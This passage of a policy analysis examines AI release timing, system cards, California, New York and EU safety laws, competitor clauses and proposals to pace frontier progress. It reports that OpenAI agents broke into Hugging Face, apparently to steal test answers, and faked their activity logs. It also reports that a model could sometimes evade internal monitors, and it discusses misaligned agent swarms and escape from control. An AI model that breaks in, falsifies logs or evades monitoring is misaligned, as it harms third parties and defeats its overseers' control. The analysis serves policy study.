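The report Google did publish gave little detail about its tests for biological and chemical risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored three labs' reports from that spring against STREAM, a checklist of what a lab should disclose about such tests. Google's report scored lowest, fully or partly meeting at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23, and OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

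Labs can also put off a safety report without labeling a release experimental. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 before publishing a safety report on it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and released GPT-4.1 in April without one. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. Developers could build products on GPT-4.1 from the first day, as they could with Google's experimental model.

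Google had changed its practice by November 2025. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview and published the model card on launch day, along with a separate report on the tests required by its safety framework. Google now rarely makes experimental releases, so the exemption Doshi described would cover very few models.

### Signs that testing has grown

The 2026 system cards are good evidence against a general collapse in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, two days after Anthropic released a competing flagship. OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, and had replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misbehaviour. The card also includes findings that a company hiding bad news would have left out. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and under adversarial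 testing it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

OpenAI revised the card several times after the launch. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the earlier run incorrectly. The mistake suggests haste, although long technical reports contain errors even without time pressure. OpenAI added the results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the same card on the day it released the models, so launching on the same day as a rival did not delay the report.

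Anthropic's competing release that day, Claude Opus 5.5, had outside evaluations and what the company called its most rigorous alignment testing. Forlini and Nolan report that it also had the same tier of safeguards as the more advanced Fable 5.1. This suggests that a contested launch doesn't always mean weaker testing. However, Anthropic's phrase "most rigorous" could refer to the number of tests, the computing power used or the time spent.

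The length of a system card is a poor measure of how much time outside testers had. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is well over 100 pages long, yet the AI Security Institute had only three working days with the model. Automation lets a lab produce more results in the same week, but it helps an outside group that has just received the model much less. OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that tests can override a launch date.

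### Separating competition from habit and cost

Testing could be short for reasons other than competition between labs. METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 after they were public and without the companies' involvement, so it had no launch date to meet. It still spent only about one working day per model on getting the best performance out of it. METR also accepts no payment for its evaluations. An evaluator with a small staff may take a week because it can't spare more time, and a lab may allow a week because it did so last time.

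Comparing contested launches with quiet ones would take years to give a clear answer. The times in the table above have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5.4 days, counting GPT-5 as 21 days and o3 as 15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ days at the usual standard of significance, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

launches in each group. If competition shortens testing by three days, that is about 50 contested launches and 50 quiet ones. Three labs that each release five models a year would take almost seven years to produce them, and there may never be 50 quiet ones.

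Labs could find out much sooner whether competition, habit or cost shortens safety testing by recording four dates for each model: when testers first received it, when the lab planned to finish testing, when it actually finished, and when it learned of a rival's plans. They could then compare each model's actual testing time with its planned time. If competition is the cause, planned testing time should shrink after a lab learns of a rival's plans and stay the same otherwise. If habit is the cause, the schedule would be equally short every time. If cost is the cause, testing time should depend on the model's size and how many evaluators were free.

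To find out whether losing days of testing matters, a researcher would also need to know which faults were discovered in the first months after each launch, and whether an existing test would have caught them. A fault is evidence against launching early if a cancelled or unfinished test would have caught it, but faults that no planned test covered, like the flattery in GPT-4o, call for better tests.

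## Which releases the safety rules cover

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and reported on it three weeks later. At the time, the United States had no deadline for such reports. California has had one since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, particular events trigger a lab's duties, so its obligations depend on whether a launch counts as one of those events.

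### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including all later post-training (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, 2025). Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with less computing is outside the law, however capable it is. Labs rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders often cannot tell which models qualify.

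A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

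Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination" with other software. The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The definition does not depend on price, the number of users or what the release is called. A research preview or an invitation-only programme is therefore a deployment if the people admitted can use the model for their own work. Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity programme for Claude Mythos Preview was a deployment by that reading.

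The law does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer sets its own test and has to explain it in its framework.

A model that only staff use needs no transparency report. But the framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model gets around human oversight there. The lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the lab sets, and the public cannot obtain them.

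New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording because legislators rewrote it based on California's law before it took effect. The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of deployment and its exception for evaluation. It is stricter in places, since the regulator has to agree to the lab's schedule for internal-use summaries and labs have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

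New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. Because development alone triggers this duty, it begins long before a launch. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts and contains nothing about the model, but the regulator can add reporting requirements later.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest developer classed as "large", with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

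### The European Union

In *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe calls the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53. The EU rules apply on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

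The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it, which can be months before anyone outside the lab sees the model.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A lab that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it places the model on the market. A lab acting in good faith can send an interim report and complete it within 15 business days. The code requires the lab to publish at most a summary, so European users may not see some of the risks reported to the AI Office.

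The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single model, so releasing a new post-trained version does not count as placing a new model on the market. Under the code, the lab updates its report if the change undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, for example because further post-training has made the model materially more capable.

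The Act is least clear about models that stay inside the lab. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. But the preamble also states that models with systemic risk, which are the ones frontier labs hold back, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The code goes further than the Act by committing signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development.

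### Four releases under these laws

The table shows how the rules apply to four kinds of release, assuming that each model exceeds the computing thresholds and that the lab has signed the European code.

| Release | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Free experimental model, open to everyone | A deployment, so a public report is due by launch | Placed on the market, so a report to the AI Office is due by launch |
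| Anonymous variant on the Arena | Probably exempt as evaluation | Probably exempt as testing, though this is less clear |
| New checkpoint behind an old alias | Public report only if the lab's framework counts the change as substantial | Same model, so an updated report only if the risk has materially changed |
| Held-back model used by staff | Confidential summaries of any risk assessment, and registration in New York | Notification once training reaches the threshold, and risk assessment under the code |

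A lab would find it hard to argue that an experimental model in a free app with millions of users was released for evaluation, even if it wants their feedback, because most of them use the app to get their own work done. The law requires evaluation to be the *primary* purpose, and Google gave two other purposes for its experimental releases in 2025.

The argument is much stronger for the Arena, where the lab wants a score. Under SB 53, Meta could have tested all 27 of its Llama 4 variants this way without publishing anything about 26 of them. Users get answers from a model whose risks nobody has reported, but they can't choose which model answers, so the Arena is inconvenient for planning an attack.

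The alias is the easiest way for a lab to release a changed model without a report, because small updates add up. Suppose a lab considers an update substantial if it raises capability by 10 points on an internal scale. If the lab compares each version with the one before, five updates of 4 points each add 20 points without triggering a report. The third update would trigger one if the lab instead compared each version with the last one it reported on. Until early 2026, Anthropic's safety framework handled this well by requiring a new assessment once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated, however small each one was.

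A report would not have caught every faulty update. The summaries SB 53 requires cover only catastrophic risks, and flattery like GPT-4o's does not meet the law's definition of one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of the rules for held-back models came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to an internal cybersecurity test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public knew about it because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

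SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover deception during evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

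The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The incident therefore arguably did qualify, though the state could answer that a break-in at one company did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York copied all four definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would make no difference if its regulator read them the same way. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the break-in.

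Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted labs to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. It made the request ten days before the legislative session ended. In November *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

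### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model at first worked only inside OpenAI's own coding tool, as Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, but SB 53 still counts that as a deployment. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on the day of the release, so it met the law's deadline. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, which SB 53 had made binding five weeks earlier.

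The accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

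OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the system card. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

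Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the launch.

SB 53 lets a lab change its framework and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later. If the clarification in the system card was such a change, OpenAI may have met the publication rule but still released a model that did not comply with the framework in force at the time. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI complied throughout. The law protects reasonable, good-faith statements a lab makes about its compliance, but that protection does not excuse a failure to comply.

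The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling is known. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this kind of difficulty. It pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI only because it had published a high risk rating for its own model. If a lab had given a similar model a lower rating, critics would have had no basis for the accusation. The law therefore makes a cautious rating legally riskier than a lenient one.

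### The order of June 2026

SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, but the federal government has shown that it can stop one by other means. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

The order was a letter under export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An online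 service rarely knows its users' citizenship, and Anthropic could hardly have established it in that time.

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and described the jailbreak as narrow (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts (WDIV, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for federal vetting of new models.

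Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because the department applied technology-transfer rules to people who only use a model on someone else's servers. Reuters's *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order.

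In effect, the government decided the models' release stage. Fable 5 went from general availability to no outside access in an afternoon. By the end of June the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners, which moved the models to the limited-access stage, and it later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Because Anthropic chose none of these steps, a competitor could learn very little from them about its strength. The order also barred some of Anthropic's own staff from using the models, whereas California and New York require only paperwork for internal use.

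### What the labs' own frameworks cover

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so what the law covers depends partly on what each framework covers. The frameworks of all three leading labs cover more than public launches.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers agents used only inside the company that are a substantial step up in capability, and incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It has no exemption for previews. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face.

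Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety review before the external launch of any model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". In September 2025 the lab extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research or resist human control. The framework would still cover a model labeled experimental, but a model below those levels does not need the review at any stage.

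Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies heavily on regular public risk reports, which also cover models that only staff use. A lab cannot avoid scheduled reports by relabelling a release or keeping a model private, as it could with rules that apply only at launch. But a report can come months after staff start relying on a model. Anthropic partly addressed this delay with a 24-hour check before it gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview.

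### Competitor clauses

Each of these labs has also published rules that let it adjust its safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, and it must announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

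Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" and would then press the US government to regulate. The 2026 policy builds this idea in by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 clause is the loosest. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

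The argument for such clauses has four premises:

1. People who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected model that is capable enough.
2. Once a rival has released such a model, another lab's safeguards prevent little additional harm.
3. Safeguards cost the lab that keeps them time, computing power and customers.
4. Those customers go to the careless rival, which gains money and influence over the industry.

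If all four hold, a careful lab that keeps its safeguards makes itself weaker without making anyone safer.

The third and fourth premises are plausible. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lab that falls three and a half months behind eventually loses about half its market share. The first premise is true of determined attackers but less so of casual ones, who tend to use whatever app they already have.

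The second premise carries most of the weight, and it holds only in some conditions. Suppose three labs sell equally capable models, and each stops a given attacker with probability $b_1$, $b_2$ or $b_3$. If the attacker tries all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is

$$1 - b_1 b_2 b_3$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two careful labs each stop 90 percent of attackers and a third lab stops fewer. The table shows what happens if the careful labs relax until they are only slightly better than the third.

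| The third lab stops | Attackers succeed if the others stay at 90% | Attackers succeed if the others relax | The same, after the third model is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 99.95% (others relax to 10%) | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% (others relax to 60%) | 64% |

In the top row, the careful labs are nearly right that their safeguards no longer matter, because relaxing them raises attackers' success rate by only 4 percentage points. In the bottom row, relaxing them raises the rate by 22 points, so a rival's mediocre safeguards are a poor reason for a lab to lower its own. Each extra lab's safeguards matter somewhat less in practice because real outcomes are not fully independent, and a trick that defeats one model often defeats others.

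The last column, which shows what happens if the third model disappears, matters more. Attackers then succeed 19 percent of the time if the careful labs have kept their safeguards, and 64 or 99 percent if they have not. The argument for relaxing safeguards is fairly strong when the third model has downloadable weights, because such a model cannot disappear. But a lab or a government can take a hosted model offline in an afternoon, as the June order showed, and a lab that had lowered its safeguards because of that model would then be the weak point.

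The second premise also applies only to misuse. A model that escapes its developer's control causes additional damage, whatever other labs have released. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been just as harmful if every rival's agents had been doing the same thing, and a second lab with equally poor controls would have caused a second one.

Critics object that if every lab has such a clause, the weakest safeguards can become the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this but doesn't prevent it, since a lab can meet the requirement by being slightly more protective than a rival with very weak safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause sets no minimum level of protection.

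The labs reply that the alternative is worse. Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI can also point to its conditions, particularly the public announcement, which would expose it to criticism. These arguments are a reasonable defence against the charge of bad faith, but they do less to answer the practical worry. The lab that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the rival's model is comparable and whether the added risk is meaningful, and it may have to decide within days of the rival's launch.

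SB 53 does not stop a lab from lowering its safeguards under a clause already in its framework. The law sets no minimum level of protection and holds each large developer to its own framework, so the lab would still be complying. OpenAI's framework also includes a promise to announce such a change, so California could penalise the company for making one in secret.

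## Whether labs should match, delay or sequence their releases

A lab with a finished model can release it immediately, give it to some users before others, or hold it back in the hope that its rivals will wait too. Supporters of these policies tend to worry about different dangers, and a policy that works against one danger can be useless against another.

### Releasing early and often

Supporters of frequent releases, a policy they call iterative deployment, argue that people adapt to a technology by using it. Employers, schools and legislators cannot prepare well for a model they have never seen. If labs release often, each new model differs less from the last and brings fewer surprises. Public use also exposes faults that testers miss, and a lab that hosts its own model can withdraw it within about a day. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman add in OpenAI's *People must remain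 in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

Frequent releases make the improvement in each release smaller. On the scale Zhang and colleagues use, the best model improves by about one unit a year, so a lab that releases four times a year improves by 0.25 units each time, and one that releases monthly by 0.08. But the total change in a year is the same, and some adaptation takes longer than a month. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, according to the figure Landolt and colleagues use. With monthly releases, two new models would arrive before the average fix was finished.

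The claim that faults show in use has good support. The public noticed within days that GPT-4o had started to flatter people, which OpenAI's tests had missed. The best objection is that some damage outlasts the model that caused it, since no lab can recall stolen data or instructions for a weapon. Supporters can reply that a lab still uses a model it keeps private, with fewer people watching for faults. That is a fair answer for models that misbehave on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face before any launch, but a poor one for misuse, because criminals can't use a model they have no access to.

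The release game can show how much harm would justify fewer releases. The table extends the earlier correction for harm, which is not part of the study by Zhang and colleagues. Without counting harm, a release costs 0.6 percent of annual market revenue, and competing labs each release four times a year.

| Expected harm per release, % of annual market revenue | Total cost to the planner | Planner's releases per lab per year |
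|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 12 |
| 0.4 to 2.4 | 1% to 3% | 6 |
| 3.4 | 4% | 4 |
| 5.4 | 6% | 4 |

A small harm halves the number of releases the planner wants, and at a harm of about 3.4 percent the planner wants four a year, the same number that competition produces. This figure depends on the price coefficient, which measures how strongly buyers react to prices and is used to convert customers' benefits into money. In the version of the study that gives those benefits less weight, the planner wants only three.

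In an illustrative market worth $100 billion a year, 3.4 percent is $3.4 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If such a disaster cost $300 billion, the expected harm from each release would reach $3.4 billion if it had about a 1.1 percent chance of causing one. With eight releases a year between the two labs, the chance of a disaster would be about 9 percent a year. Within this model, someone who thinks the risk is far lower should favour more releases.

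The calculation also assumes that each release adds risk. If the risk depends instead on how capable the models are, splitting a year's progress into more releases doesn't increase it.

### Giving defenders a head start

Sequenced access is a response to misuse, particularly cyberattacks. The argument is that a new model helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders take longer to benefit because they have to test fixes and persuade people to install them. If a lab can keep the model from attackers for a while, defenders can use that time to catch up. The lab should then wait as long as the protection outweighs the drawbacks of the delay.

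Landolt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and the other players respond to it. The lab is the leader, and the other players are an attacker and a defender who maintains some software. The lab chooses a window of $W$ weeks during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game.

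Each week, both sides attempt one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or study a shipped patch to work out what it fixes. The chance that a step succeeds depends on the player's model. Once the exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of computers still without the patch. Users take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The lab's payoff from a window is

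$$U(W) = u(W) - cW$$

where $u(W)$ is the defender's welfare, which falls with damage and with the cost of the defender's own work, and $c$ is what each week of delay costs the lab.

Because nobody can observe the weekly chances of success directly, Landolt and colleagues estimated them with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts judges a quantity from shared evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The panel read benchmark results on hacking and software repair and rated five models. It estimated the weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit at 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent with Claude Mythos Preview. The chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 percent.

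A step that succeeds with probability $p$ each week takes $1/p$ weeks on average. The table adds up these times across the steps, using the panel's average ratings. It simplifies the full game by leaving out the route through shipped patches and each side's strategy.

| Model that both sides use | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
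| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better models speed up both the attacker and the defender, but they speed up the attacker more. When both sides have the same model, the defender is slightly ahead with the two oldest models and three weeks behind with Mythos Preview. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships after about 10 weeks and the exploit works after about 12. The difference between the two sides' models therefore matters more than how capable a model they share.

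The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is a week's damage from an exploit that nobody has patched against. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

The lab chooses a limited window because a permanent gap would cost it too much. For Mythos Preview and two software flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the lab 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total. With only one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks.

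To test these results, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of ratings for each pair of successive models, based on the spread of the panel's opinions. Giving the defender some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. The draws probably understate the uncertainty, because the panel's five personas all come from one model and share its blind spots. They also fix the penalty for delay at 0.05, which Landolt and colleagues chose from the range where an intermediate window is best. The 24-week figure therefore depends heavily on that choice. The benefit of having some window is better supported, since it held for Mythos Preview at every delay penalty they examined.

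The model's most serious gap is that it includes only one lab. If a rival releases an equally capable AI model to everyone in week 8, attackers have the same capabilities from then on, and the rest of a 24-week window protects nobody. Competition also increases the commercial loss from waiting. By the market-share formula used earlier, if a lab's products were always 24 weeks behind its rivals', its share would fall from 27 to about 9 percent. Landolt and colleagues leave competing labs to future work.

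A lab can reduce this cost by selling the model with its dangerous skills blocked, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. This is probably the best practical reply to the objection, although it works only while the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

Sequenced access suits software because defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. A head start is much less useful against biological weapons, since defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities in 24 weeks. A head start gives no protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, because the defenders' copy could be the one that escapes.

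### Agreeing to slow down

Delay is mainly a response to the danger of losing control. Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

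His plan has three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers to less careful rivals, so the later steps depend on others joining in.

In Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed a law along these lines and described what Anthropic was already doing:

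- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff to other work, including alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
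- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it has not yet trained, so customers will notice only the pause on releases. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

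The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement.

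Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training delay was a sacrifice. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. A lab that was not ready to train gives up nothing by delaying, so a delay on its own fails Spence's condition for a signal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares even rose on the news. Moving 100 researchers is more convincing, because it is expensive and those researchers would know if it had not happened.

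Amodei argues that one lab's restraint makes a difference because rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and considers its safety standards far too low to justify that. Copying can also lower standards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safeguards in February 2026 and committed to matching its competitors' efforts.

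In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the leading company should decide how fast the race goes. A slowdown is most attractive to the leader because it can preserve their lead. This is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't settle whether the pace is too fast.

The deepest disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but hopes for an extra year or two. He also writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so that extra time could use up the entire lead. He wants stricter export controls to protect the lead, and without them or an agreement with China, even his moderate plan is hard to complete.

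### Perplexity as a speed limit

A limit on progress needs something to measure. Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with labs having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each one. For a yardstick they pointed to perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

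$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The natural logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

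Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. Labs could each promise to keep their models' loss above a certain level until they are better at understanding and monitoring them.

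Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, arguing that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that labs can easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example of what loss misses. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning, while GPT-4o scored 127.

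In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of frontier labs, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

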